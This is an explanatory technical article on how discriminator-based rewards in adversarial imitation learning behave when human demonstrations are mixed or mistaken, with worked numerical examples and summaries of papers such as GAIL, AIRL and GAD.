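# What discriminator-based rewards learn from mixed and mistaken human demonstrations

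## How a discriminator turns demonstrations into a reward

In imitation learning, a machine learning model learns a task from recorded examples of someone doing it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as learning to act by copying one or more proficient agents, whom the field collectively calls "the expert". Each example is a demonstration, such as the path of a robot arm that a person steered or a written answer to a question. The person or program that produced it is the demonstrator. The model being trained is a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

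The simplest imitation method, behavioral cloning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in a given situation. Small errors compound because a robot that drifts slightly off the demonstrated path soon reaches positions that no demonstration covers, where its predictions get worse. Adversarial imitation learning instead trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's own behavior, and rewards the policy for behavior that the discriminator classifies as a demonstration. Because the policy learns by acting, it can also learn to recover from its own drift. But the reward depends on whatever features the discriminator uses, and human demonstrations differ from a policy's behavior in many ways that have nothing to do with doing the task well.

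The method grew out of image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other, a generator that produced images and a discriminator that estimated the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Ho and Ermon (2016) applied the idea to control problems in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and most later work builds on their algorithm, GAIL. An image generator improves by following a gradient back through the discriminator. In GAIL, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains, the policy instead gets a reward for confusing the discriminator and learns through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The demonstrations came from policies that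 reinforcement learning had already trained on the true objective, not from people.

### One round of training

GAIL and its descendants repeat the same few steps. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes them clearly, again with demonstrations from a trained policy.

1. Run the current policy and record its behavior. For a robot this is a series of situations and actions; for a language model, a set of answers to the prompts that the demonstrators answered.
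2. Train the discriminator, D, on a mixture of demonstrations (label 1) and recorded policy behavior (label 0), so that it outputs the probability that an item came from the demonstrations.
3. Turn D's output for each piece of policy behavior into a reward.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, so that actions with high rewards become more probable.

The next round starts with the changed policy. Ho and Ermon alternated one small update of the discriminator with one update of the policy, and limited how far the policy could move each time. Fully training the discriminator in every round would be slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that with a finite dataset the discriminator would overfit, meaning it would memorize individual examples.

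Retraining the discriminator matters because a policy soon finds behavior that an old discriminator misjudges. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and retrained discriminators in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their method, GAD (generative adversarial distillation), trains a small language model to imitate answers written by GPT-5-Chat, a larger OpenAI model. When they froze the discriminator before training the small model against it, the small model began producing overlong answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word pieces) after about 300 steps. When they retrained the discriminator throughout, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

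### The ideal discriminator and three rewards

We need two definitions to say what D converges to with unlimited data and capacity. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often each pair of situation and action occurs when that policy acts, usually with less weight on later steps. Ho and Ermon use it because each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches the demonstrator's frequencies also matches the demonstrator's choices. The frequency of a given pair is p_demo in the demonstrations and p_policy under the policy, each scaled to sum to one over all pairs. The density ratio is r = p_demo / p_policy, so a pair with r = 3 is three times as common in the demonstrations as under the policy.

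Now take a single pair and let d be the discriminator's output for it. With equal numbers of demonstrations and policy samples, the training objective rewards the discriminator in proportion to

p_demo · ln d + p_policy · ln(1 − d).

The slope of this expression in d is p_demo/d − p_policy/(1 − d). Setting it to zero gives the ideal discriminator, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived for images:

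D* = p_demo / (p_demo + p_policy).

This implies D*/(1 − D*) = r, so the ideal discriminator carries the same information as the density ratio. Researchers commonly use the discriminator to build one of three rewards: ln D, −ln(1 − D), or the difference ln D − ln(1 − D), which for the ideal discriminator equals ln r, the log density ratio. GAIL used the second. A successor, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), introduced the third.

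| Behavior | r | D* | ln D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times rarer in the demonstrations | 1/9 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| Equally common in both | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Nine times as common in the demonstrations | 9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

Here a high D always means "demonstration". Some papers use the opposite convention. In Ho and Ermon's paper, a high D means "policy", and the policy minimizes ln D; *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* follows them. Replacing their D with 1 − D turns this into maximizing the reward −ln(1 − D).

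All three rewards rise with r, so they rank any two behaviors in the same order. They differ in scale and sign, and the sign matters a good deal over a whole episode. The reward −ln(1 − D) is always positive, so a policy can collect more of it just by keeping the episode going, while ln D is always negative, so a policy can lose less by ending early. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 policies to compare such choices in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They found that the positive reward did much better on tasks where an episode stops when the robot falls over, and they attributed this largely to the bias toward long episodes rather than to real imitation. The advantage disappeared once they added an artificial end state that removes the incentive.

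Rewards also differ in how heavily they can penalize a policy. With an ideal discriminator, the log density ratio has no lower limit, so the penalty for doing something the demonstrators never did can be unbounded. Training on −ln(1 − D) corresponds to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of mismatch that stays finite. Orsini and colleagues found that the log density ratio worked best with demonstrations from trained policies, while −ln(1 − D) worked best with human ones. They suspect that the finite penalty helps because a robot often cannot reproduce human behavior exactly. However, they had human demonstrations for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand.

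Actual discriminators only approximate D*, because they are networks fitted to a limited sample and must extrapolate to behavior outside it. The same study found that discriminators needed more regularization (techniques that limit overfitting) with human demonstrations than with artificial ones, which suggests that human quirks are easier to memorize.

### The label records origin, not quality

The labels record only whether an item came from the demonstrations (1) or the policy (0). No one has to check whether the demonstrator did the task well, and D* contains no term for it. The assumption that demonstrations are good comes instead from the word "proficient" in the definition of imitation learning.

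Suppose human operators fumbled a grasp in 20 of 100 attempts, and the policy reaches the same position equally often but fumbles in 5 of 100. The fumble then has a density ratio of 4, D* is 0.8, and the log-ratio reward is 1.39. A clean grasp has a ratio of 80/95 and a reward of −0.17, so on that step the policy gets more reward for fumbling than for succeeding. As it fumbles more often, the ratio falls, and at 20 in 100 both actions get zero reward. If the policy had started at 40 in 100, the same reward formula would have pushed it toward fewer fumbles. A discriminator-based reward therefore measures where the policy's current frequencies fall below or exceed the demonstrators', so the reward for a given action can change during training. In the ideal case, training ends when the frequencies match and D is 1/2 everywhere.

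Other kinds of learned reward start from a judgment. In preference learning, a person picks the better of two outputs. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat preferences and demonstrations as separate kinds of human feedback. They note that demonstrations underdetermine the reward because many different reward functions explain the same behavior. A record of what someone did therefore can't establish which parts of the behavior the person intended.

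Recent work on language models makes the distinction easy to miss because it uses the vocabulary of preference. Chi and colleagues train GAD's discriminator on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, the standard way to fit human preference judgments, but they always label GPT-5-Chat's answer as the preferred one. The optimal score is again the log density ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) use a critic that reasons in words about two answers before choosing. They describe its task as picking the better answer or declaring a tie, but in training their method, RARO, gives the critic full reward for identifying the expert's answer, even if the other answer is better.

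Origin can still be a very good stand-in for quality. Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers removed every puzzle it failed to solve. A small model trained with RARO solved 54.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 40.7% for one trained to predict the demonstrated answers and 57.7% for one trained with a verifier, an automatic check of whether an output is correct. In data like these, "written by GPT-5" and "correct" mean nearly the same thing, so the critic loses little by learning to recognize the first. GAD benefits from a similar gap between teacher and student. On a test of chat answers scored by GPT-4o, its largest student rose from 50.0 to 52.1, about level with the teacher's 51.7. Neither experiment shows what happens when the demonstrations contain a fair number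 of mistakes.

The policy's initial training also affects what the discriminator learns. *TAD* (2026) applies a discriminator-based reward to robot policies that take in images and instructions, using a teacher policy's trajectories as demonstrations. TAD's student is first trained on different data from the teacher, whereas GAD's student is first trained on the teacher's own answers. A discriminator may therefore easily distinguish TAD's student from the teacher at first, simply because of the difference in training data.

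### What varies in human demonstrations

Human demonstrations are rarely as uniform as GPT-5's puzzle solutions. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), a paper on collecting data from people who steer robots remotely, notes large differences between operators. Its example is BridgeData V2, a set of more than 60,000 robot trajectories, some of them suboptimal. There are several kinds of differences, and a reward should treat each kind differently.

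Skill is how well a demonstrator does the task. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer simulated robot arms and sorted them into a better, an okay and a worse pair. The less skilled pairs took longer. The researchers then used behavioral cloning, which has no discriminator, to teach a robot to fit a square nut onto a rod. The policy succeeded in 58.7% of trials when it learned from the better pair and 22.0% when it learned from the worse pair. Written demonstrations also vary in skill, as when one person answers a mathematics question with a complete derivation and another leaves out a step the reader needed.

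Style is a difference between demonstrations that does not affect how well the task gets done, such as whether an operator picks up a can from above or from the side, or whether a poet uses rhyme or free verse. Cai and colleagues trained RARO on about 40,000 published poems, their only set of open-ended human demonstrations. The rewards of the policy and the critic swung up and down during training, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the variety of equally valid styles or just instability. The policy still improved overall, and GPT-5, as judge, preferred its poems to the human originals in 25% of comparisons.

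Demonstrations can contain random or systematic errors. Random errors vary from one occasion to the next, so each particular wrong action is rare. For example, a hand slips and the gripper closes beside the object, or a typist hits a neighboring key. Systematic errors recur whenever the situation does. A writer who believes that the possessive "its" has an apostrophe will put one there every time. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes fine-tuning π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, on demonstrations that people gave on real robots. Delays and awkward controls had led the operators into detours, and the resulting policies kept about 90% of the extra path length. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than a discriminator, but it shows that a model can learn nearly all of a repeated inefficiency, even from successful demonstrations.

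The last kind of variation comes from the recording process. A slow connection puts pauses into a robot trajectory, and text copied from a website may keep stray formatting codes. In Orsini and colleagues' door and hammer data, the human demonstrators could stop whenever they judged the task finished, so their recordings varied in length, and some ran past 200 steps. The policy had no way to stop and always ran for exactly 200 steps, so it could not fully match the demonstrations however well it handled the door. The researchers suspect that the policy had to make similar movements at a different speed to fit the fixed length, and that this is why, with human data, discriminators worked better when they received only the situations and not the actions.

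## What the reward becomes when demonstrators are mixed

So far p_demo has stood for the behavior of a single expert. Most sets of human demonstrations pool recordings from several people. Suppose demonstrator i supplies a share w_i of the recorded steps, where the shares add up to one, and let p_i be how often each pair of situation and action occurs when that person does the task. The discriminator's training data then follow the weighted average

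p_demo = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … = Σ w_i p_i.

The formula for the ideal discriminator stays the same, except that this average replaces the expert. The formula has no term for who gave each demonstration or how skilled they were.

### What a perfect match reproduces

Once the policy's frequencies match those of the pool, it makes each error as often as the pool does. To find its choices in one situation s, divide the pooled frequency of each action a by the pooled frequency of the situation:

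π(a | s) = Σ w_i p_i(s) π_i(a | s) / Σ w_i p_i(s).

Here p_i(s) is how often demonstrator i is in situation s, and π_i(a | s) is the probability that they then take action a. A demonstrator's influence therefore depends on how much of the data from that situation is theirs. Suppose two people record equally many demonstrations of a grasp. One succeeds on the first try, while the other fumbles twice and so faces the same position three times. The second person then supplies three quarters of the data on what to do from that position. Clumsy demonstrators can therefore have the most influence in the situations they handle worst.

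Matching also limits how well the policy can do. If each pair of situation and action has a score, the policy's average score is Σ w_i times the average score of demonstrator i, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) similarly prove in *Transcendence* that a model trained to predict demonstrators' actions never beats the best demonstrator if it reproduces the mixture. Their proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the example in every situation. They note that the limit may fail without this assumption, for instance if the examples of each situation came mainly from people who handle it well.

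### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, demonstrators face a situation with seven possible actions: a good one, a bad one called H (for habit), and five other wrong ones. Sixty percent of the demonstrators choose the good action 95% of the time and each of the five other wrong actions 1%. The remaining 40% have the habit and choose H 90% of the time, the good action 5%, and each of the five others 1%. Everyone reaches the situation equally often, so the pooled frequency of the good action is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and that of H is 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36.

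In this example, H is a systematic error and the other five errors are random. The last two columns give the log density ratio, ln r, which is the reward in AIRL. The uniform policy chooses all seven actions equally often. The competent policy chooses the good action 99% of the time, H 0.5% of the time and each random error 0.1% of the time.

| Action | Without the habit (60%) | With the habit (40%) | Pool | ln r, uniform policy | ln r, competent policy |
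|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.42 | −0.52 |
| H | 0 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 4.28 |
| Each of five others | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −2.66 | 2.30 |

Against the uniform policy, the reward handles random errors roughly as one would want. Each error is about fourteen times rarer in the pool than under the policy, so it gets a large penalty. H gets a positive reward because it is two and a half times as common in the pool as under the policy.

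More generally, suppose a share w of the demonstrators makes an error with probability q and the rest never make it. The error has a positive log-ratio reward whenever wq is greater than the frequency with which the policy makes it. With seven actions and a uniform policy, that threshold is 1/7, so a habit as strong as this one would get a positive reward once 16% of the demonstrators had it. With a hundred actions, just over 1% would be enough. Random errors stay below the threshold because people spread them over many actions.

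### A policy that is better than its demonstrators

In the last column of the table, the competent policy already chooses the good action more often than either group of demonstrators does, but the reward now favors every mistake over the good action. H is 72 times as common in the pool as under the policy, and each random error is ten times as common. The good action is rarer in the pool than under the policy, so it gets a negative reward. The other two standard rewards give the same ranking.

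As with the fumbled grasp earlier, errors receive a reward because the policy makes fewer of them than the pool does. The good action's reward is −0.52, slightly below the competent policy's average of −0.48, so a reinforcement learning update makes the good action less likely.

How fast this happens depends on how far each update may move the policy. Researchers often control that with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that averages the log ratio between two distributions. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy maximizes its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the previous policy. The best new policy is then proportional to

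old policy × exp(reward / β).

With the log density ratio as the reward and β = 1, the old policy cancels out and the new policy matches the pool after one update. With β = 2 and a new ideal discriminator for each update, the competent policy's probability of choosing H would rise from 0.5% to 5%, 15%, 24% and 30% over four updates, approaching 36% with further updates. Its probability of choosing the good action would fall from 99% to 66% over the same updates.

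Real training would usually start more slowly, because a policy has to take an action before it can get a reward for it. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) train small language models on answers written by GPT-5 Chat. They sample eight answers to each prompt and score each one relative to the other seven. If a policy chose H 0.5% of the time, H would appear in only about 4% of these groups of eight, though its reward would be large when it did.

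Whether a policy starts out better than its demonstrators depends on its earlier training. GAD's student starts close to its teacher because it first learns to predict the teacher's answers. A policy first trained the same way on the pool in the table would start with H near 36%, and the density ratios would all be near one. The competent case is more likely when a policy's skill comes from elsewhere, as when developers give a strong language model demonstrations by writers who know less about the subject.

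Li and colleagues raise this problem for self-play fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to prefer a dataset's answers over its own earlier ones. They point out that for many prompts the dataset's answer may be about as good as the model's, or partly worse, and that the learned reward can then overfit to these comparisons. Their experiments don't isolate this effect. They used 50,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset written by a chatbot. After one round of a standard self-play method, their largest model scored 77.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 78.0% before. It also did worse on one other test and better on two, but changes this small and mixed could have other causes.

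They address this by keeping the reward within fixed limits. For an ideal discriminator, the bounded reward they derive is proportional to 2D − 1. In the example, with limits of −1 and 1, the competent policy would get −0.25 for the good action, 0.97 for H and 0.82 for each random error. The limits stop one rare action from dominating an update, which should make training steadier, but they don't change the ranking of the actions.

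### Taking the most common action

A policy that matches the pool chooses the good action 59% of the time. If developers then had it always take its most probable action, it would choose the good one every time and do better than any demonstrator. Like a majority vote, this removes random errors, which are too scattered to outnumber the good choices. In this example it also removes the systematic error, because only a minority of demonstrators make it.

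Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Training used no discriminator, but a model trained this way also learns to reproduce a pool of demonstrators. They then lowered the sampling temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely moves. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. For the model trained on players up to 1000, the gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Its estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

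The third model did not surpass its demonstrators. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In positions that occur often enough to compare, the stronger players' moves were also less varied. This would be consistent with most of these players sharing the same remaining errors, although the study did not sort the errors by kind.

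The vote fails once most demonstrators have the habit. If 60% of the demonstrators in the example have it instead of 40%, the pool contains the good action 41% of the time and H 54%. Against the uniform policy, the log density ratios are 1.05 for the good action and 1.33 for H. Against the competent policy, they are −0.88 and 4.68. H now has the higher reward in both comparisons, and a policy that always takes the most common action is always wrong. More demonstrations from the same population would only make the estimates of these frequencies more precise. Nothing in the frequencies distinguishes a widespread mistake from a widespread good practice, so correcting the reward would require outside information or giving better demonstrators more weight.

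### Refitted and frozen discriminators

The results so far assume that researchers refit the discriminator as the policy changes. With this refitting, the discriminator's reward stops favoring any action once the policy matches the pool. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that training converges to this match if the discriminator is ideal in every round.

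*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) contains a related proof for SPIN, the self-play method that Li and colleagues tested. It shows that moving the model toward the data lowers the training loss as long as their distributions differ. The loss initially falls at a rate proportional to the sum of the KL divergences from the data to the model and from the model to the data. Both divergences are zero when the distributions match.

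The same sum shows where the pressure to change comes from in the worked example. With the original pool, the sum is 2.60 for the uniform policy, and 68% of it comes from the five random errors, which the policy makes far too often. For the competent policy, the sum is 1.83, and 83% of it comes from H. Imitation therefore mostly removes random errors at first, and by the time the policy is competent, the habit is most of what it still has to learn from this pool.

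In practice, a policy may never come close to matching the demonstrations. Ma and colleagues measured how often GAD's discriminator could tell GPT-5 Chat's answers from the student's latest ones. Its accuracy averaged 89% over 748 updates, whereas a perfect match would give 50%. The reward was therefore still changing the policy throughout the run, and the final policy depended partly on when training stopped.

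The paper's method is a compromise between refitting and freezing the discriminator. It draws half of each discriminator batch from the student's current answers and half from those of recent earlier versions, so that a single update can't change the reward too abruptly. Across two students, three judge models and four test sets, this raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over GAD. All the demonstrations came from one model, so the experiment did not test mixed demonstrators.

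The worked example suggests how including older behavior would change the rewards. Suppose the discriminator compares the original pool with an equal mixture of the uniform and competent policies. The log density ratios become 0.04 for the good action, 1.58 for H and −1.97 for each random error. Including the clumsier policy penalizes random errors again, but H still earns the highest reward. The example exaggerates the benefit, because Ma and colleagues keep only about sixteen steps of history and a policy changes little in that time.

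A frozen discriminator behaves differently because its reward for an action stays the same however often the policy repeats it. The policy can therefore maximize the reward by always choosing the highest-scoring action. If researchers train the discriminator against the uniform policy before freezing it, the good action scores highest, at 1.42, and the resulting policy does better than every demonstrator. If they train it against the competent policy instead, H scores highest, at 4.28, and the policy learns to choose H every time. The two cases share the same demonstrations and reward formula and differ only in the policy used to train the discriminator.

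Training against a poor policy does not make a frozen discriminator safe. When the habit is in the majority, even a discriminator trained against the uniform policy gives H the highest reward. Real discriminators are also unreliable on behavior they have never seen, such as the overlong answers in Chi and colleagues' experiment.

Many systems keep a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, and this softens the result. If the reference is the policy that the frozen discriminator trained against, the formula above applies with the reference in place of the old policy. At β = 1 the best policy is exactly the pool. At β = 0.5 it overshoots:

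- Trained against the uniform policy, the frozen reward leads to the good action 73% of the time and H 27%.
- Trained against the competent policy, it leads to H 97% of the time and the good action 1%.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such a penalty leaves every action with a nonzero probability, as long as the reference policy does too. The paper presents this as a guarantee against collapse onto one action, but the guarantee can be very weak. With the penalty weight of 0.001 that Ma and colleagues use, every action in the worked example except the highest-scoring one would have a negligible probability. A penalty for moving away from the previous policy is weaker still if the reward is frozen, because the reference moves along with the policy. K updates then have the same effect as one update with β divided by K.

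Maximizing a frozen reward can also remove harmless variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies often converge on a few of many solutions even when all earn nearly the same reward. A policy could therefore end up with only one of two styles even if the frozen discriminator scores them equally.

AIRL offers another way to keep a reward after training. Its discriminator has the form D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where f is a learned function and π is the policy's probability for the action. Yu and colleagues explain that after training, f recovers the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. When the policy matches the pooled demonstrations perfectly, D is 1/2, so exp(f) must equal the pooled probability of the action. In the worked example, f would be −0.53 for the good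 action, −1.02 for H and −4.61 for each random error. Unlike the log density ratio, f still differs between actions at the match, and a new policy that maximized it would choose the most common action. However, treating f as a measure of quality assumes that people choose better actions more often. H scores much higher than the random errors only because 40% of the demonstrators have the habit.

### Covering every demonstrator or settling on some

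A policy may be unable to match the pool. A common kind of robot policy, for example, outputs a single bell curve over steering angles, so it can't represent "hard left or hard right, but never straight ahead". What the policy learns then depends on which measure of mismatch the training minimizes. The forward KL divergence averages ln(p_demo / p_policy) over the demonstrations, and the reverse KL averages ln(p_policy / p_demo) over the policy's own behavior. *f-GAIL* (2020) explains that, because of this difference in weighting, forward KL favors covering all the common behaviors, while reverse KL favors concentrating on one. Forward KL heavily penalizes a policy for leaving out something demonstrators often do, and reverse KL heavily penalizes it for doing things they rarely do.

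Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that behavioral cloning minimizes the forward KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the policy's choices of action. AIRL minimizes the reverse KL, and GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with an optional term that encourages varied actions. A policy with enough capacity minimizes all three by matching the pool, so the choice of divergence affects the final policy only when something prevents a match.

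To see the difference in the original pool, suppose a policy has only three options. It can choose the good action 97% of the time, choose H 97% of the time, or choose all seven actions equally often. In the first two options, each remaining action is chosen 0.5% of the time. The table shows each option's mismatch with the pool, where lower is better.

| Available policy | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
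|---|---|---|---|
| Good action 97% | 1.28 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| H 97% | 2.49 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| All seven equally | 1.04 | 0.27 | 1.56 |

Forward KL is lower for the policy that spreads its choices, although that policy is wrong six times in seven. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence are lower for the policy that commits to the good action. If the habit were in the majority, however, reverse KL would be lower for committing to H (0.53) than for committing to the good action (0.79). Which group the policy settles on therefore depends on how many people act that way, as in a majority vote.

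Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue for reverse KL with the example of a driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A policy that fits a single bell curve to both steers into the obstacle. They compared reverse KL with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon on two small constructed problems. In the first, the expert chose equally between two actions and never took a third. The learner could commit to one of the expert's actions or use a mixed policy that sometimes took the third. Reverse KL led it to commit, while the other two measures led to the mixed policy. In the second, a three-by-three grid with an undesirable center, reverse KL produced a path around one side, and the other two produced paths through the middle. Jensen–Shannon was the least predictable of the three, and the policy it favored in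 the first problem depended on how random the policies were.

Chi and colleagues ran a similar toy test of GAD. The teacher was an artificial distribution with several peaks over ten outputs, and the student could represent only one peak. A student trained to predict the teacher's outputs spread its probability across all of them, whereas the GAD student concentrated on peaks it could reach. The researchers think this tendency helps a small language model learn from a larger one.

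Larger experiments have not settled the matter because their demonstrations were not varied enough. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared AIRL with FAIRL, their own adversarial method for minimizing forward KL, on four simulated robots. The two methods performed about equally well, and both did far better than behavioral cloning. But each set of demonstrations came from a trained policy with one way of moving, and the researchers say a proper test would need experts who behave in several ways. Ke and colleagues had the same limitation in their robot simulations, and also had to mix in some of the true task reward to make training reliable.

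The divergence a method minimizes can also be a poor guide to which actions it rewards during training. FAIRL's reward is −r ln r, which does not always rise with the density ratio. Against the uniform policy in the worked example, it gives −5.9 to the good action, −2.3 to H and +0.2 to each random error. Averaged over the policy's behavior, these rewards equal minus the forward KL divergence, but each policy update treats them as fixed, so an update can move the policy away from the pool. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that FAIRL covers the demonstrations from the outside in, starting with rare behavior. When Chirra and colleagues compared reward formulas on simulated robots and simple video games, FAIRL did poorly on both. They suspect that its steep, unlimited penalties made training unstable.

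There are good arguments for imitating some demonstrators rather than averaging them all. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) warns that averaging different behaviors can be dangerous, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that concentrating on part of the demonstrated behavior lets a model imitate some aspects perfectly and discard others. Both arguments are convincing when the alternatives are equally good, as with passing on the left or the right. If one alternative is a mistake, the outcome depends on which behavior is more common and, as Ke and colleagues point out, on where the policy starts. A policy that starts near the mistaken behavior may stay there even when most demonstrators do better.

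## Cues that reveal the demonstrator or the recording

In the worked example, the discriminator received one action at a time, with no sign of who had chosen it. Real recordings contain much more information, because operators move a gripper in different ways and a camera may show a scratch or a shadow that was only there on the day of recording. A spurious cue is a feature that separates demonstrations from policy behavior but has nothing to do with the task.

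A cue affects the reward only while its frequency differs between the demonstrations and the policy's behavior. If a third of the demonstrations show a tilted gripper and the policy also tilts it a third of the time, the density ratio is one and the tilt doesn't help the discriminator tell them apart. The cue keeps affecting the reward if the policy can't reproduce it, as with the color of the robot in the recordings, or if the policy can reproduce it but doesn't.

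If a cue is unrelated to how well the task gets done, the density ratio of a behavior is a product, r = r_cue × r_task. For an ideal discriminator, GAIL's reward −ln(1 − D) equals ln(1 + r). Without the cue, a good action with a task ratio of 9 gets 2.30, and a bad one with a ratio of 1/9 gets 0.11. If the policy's recordings also carry a mark that is a thousand times rarer in the demonstrations, the two rewards shrink to 0.009 and 0.0001. The good action still gets the higher reward, but the gap falls from 2.20 to about 0.009, which training noise can easily hide. The log density ratio keeps the full gap in theory, because the cue only subtracts a constant. In practice, a network that already classifies almost everything correctly from the mark gets little training signal about the task.

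### When one person makes every choice

Suppose a robot must pass ten identical obstacles, returning to the center of the path after each. Half the demonstrators always pass on the left and half always pass on the right. A policy that flips a fair coin at each obstacle matches the pool's frequencies at every step, so a discriminator that receives one situation and one action cannot tell the policy from the demonstrators. But every demonstrator stays on one side for all ten obstacles, and the policy does so with a probability of only 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. A discriminator that receives whole trajectories can therefore detect the policy whenever it switches sides.

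| Consecutive choices the discriminator reads | Share of the policy's sequences that are consistent | r for a consistent sequence | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 16 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 512 | 99.9% |

The discriminator only has to learn that the choices within a demonstration are correlated, which doesn't require information about who the demonstrators are or how many there were. Ho and Ermon's result that each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy does not rule this out, because it covers only policies that act on the current situation alone. In the pooled demonstrations, the choice at the ninth obstacle also depends on who is steering.

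How the policy can respond depends on its memory. A language model reads its own earlier words, so it can keep to one style throughout an answer. A robot policy that acts only on the current image has no record of which side it chose last time, but it can always go left. The best possible discriminator then identifies the source correctly only 75% of the time instead of 99.9%. A discriminator that reads whole trajectories therefore pushes such a policy toward copying one demonstrator.

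Suppose one operator always grasps cleanly but places the object carelessly, while another always fumbles the grasp but places the object well. A policy that grasps cleanly and places well would beat both, yet no demonstration contains that combination. A discriminator that scores whole trajectories gives it a density ratio of zero, the lowest possible. One that scores single steps does not penalize the combination itself, though it still compares how often each step occurs in the demonstrations and in the policy's behavior.

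Existing systems differ in how much of a demonstration the discriminator receives. GAD's discriminator receives a whole answer, so it can pick up habits that run through a text. The discriminator in *TAD* receives eight joint positions from a single moment and compares only their overall frequencies. The function that reduces a behavior to chosen properties before the discriminator receives it is called a feature map, and similar reductions exist for text. The feature map in *TAD* removes most of what could identify a demonstrator, but it also removes the position of the object the robot is supposed to move.

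### How recognizable people are

People have much subtler habits than always turning left. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to identify chess players from their moves alone. They used blitz games played on Lichess between 2013 and 2020 by people with average ratings between 1000 and 2000. They trained a network on 63.7 million games by 16,181 players to turn each game into a list of numbers, with similar lists for games by the same player. To identify an unknown player, the researchers averaged the lists for 100 of that player's games and looked for the closest match among the candidates, each represented by 100 other games.

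The method picked the right player from 2,844 candidates 86% of the time, even though the network had never trained on the players it had to identify. This figure excludes the first 14 moves of each game, which many players repeat from memory. With the openings included, accuracy rose to 98%, but a simple comparison of opening moves reached 93%. Among 41,184 candidates, accuracy without the openings was 54%.

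When the researchers considered only players with ratings close to 1900, accuracy was 92.6%, so skill does not explain the result. Accuracy was only 31% for high-ranked players, who were far stronger than anyone in the training data.

This experiment shows that the cue exists, but it doesn't show that a reward used it. A discriminator in imitation learning usually scores one trajectory or answer at a time, whereas the chess method averaged over 100 games. But the discriminator's task is also easier, because it doesn't need to identify the demonstrator.

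A few seconds of movement can be enough to identify a person. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. After training on five minutes of movement per person, their classifier identified players in later sessions with 94.33% accuracy from 100 seconds of movement and 73.20% from ten seconds. Robot operators sometimes use the same kind of headset and hand controller, but a robot trajectory doesn't record the operator's height or head movements, so these figures probably overstate how identifiable the operator is to the discriminator.

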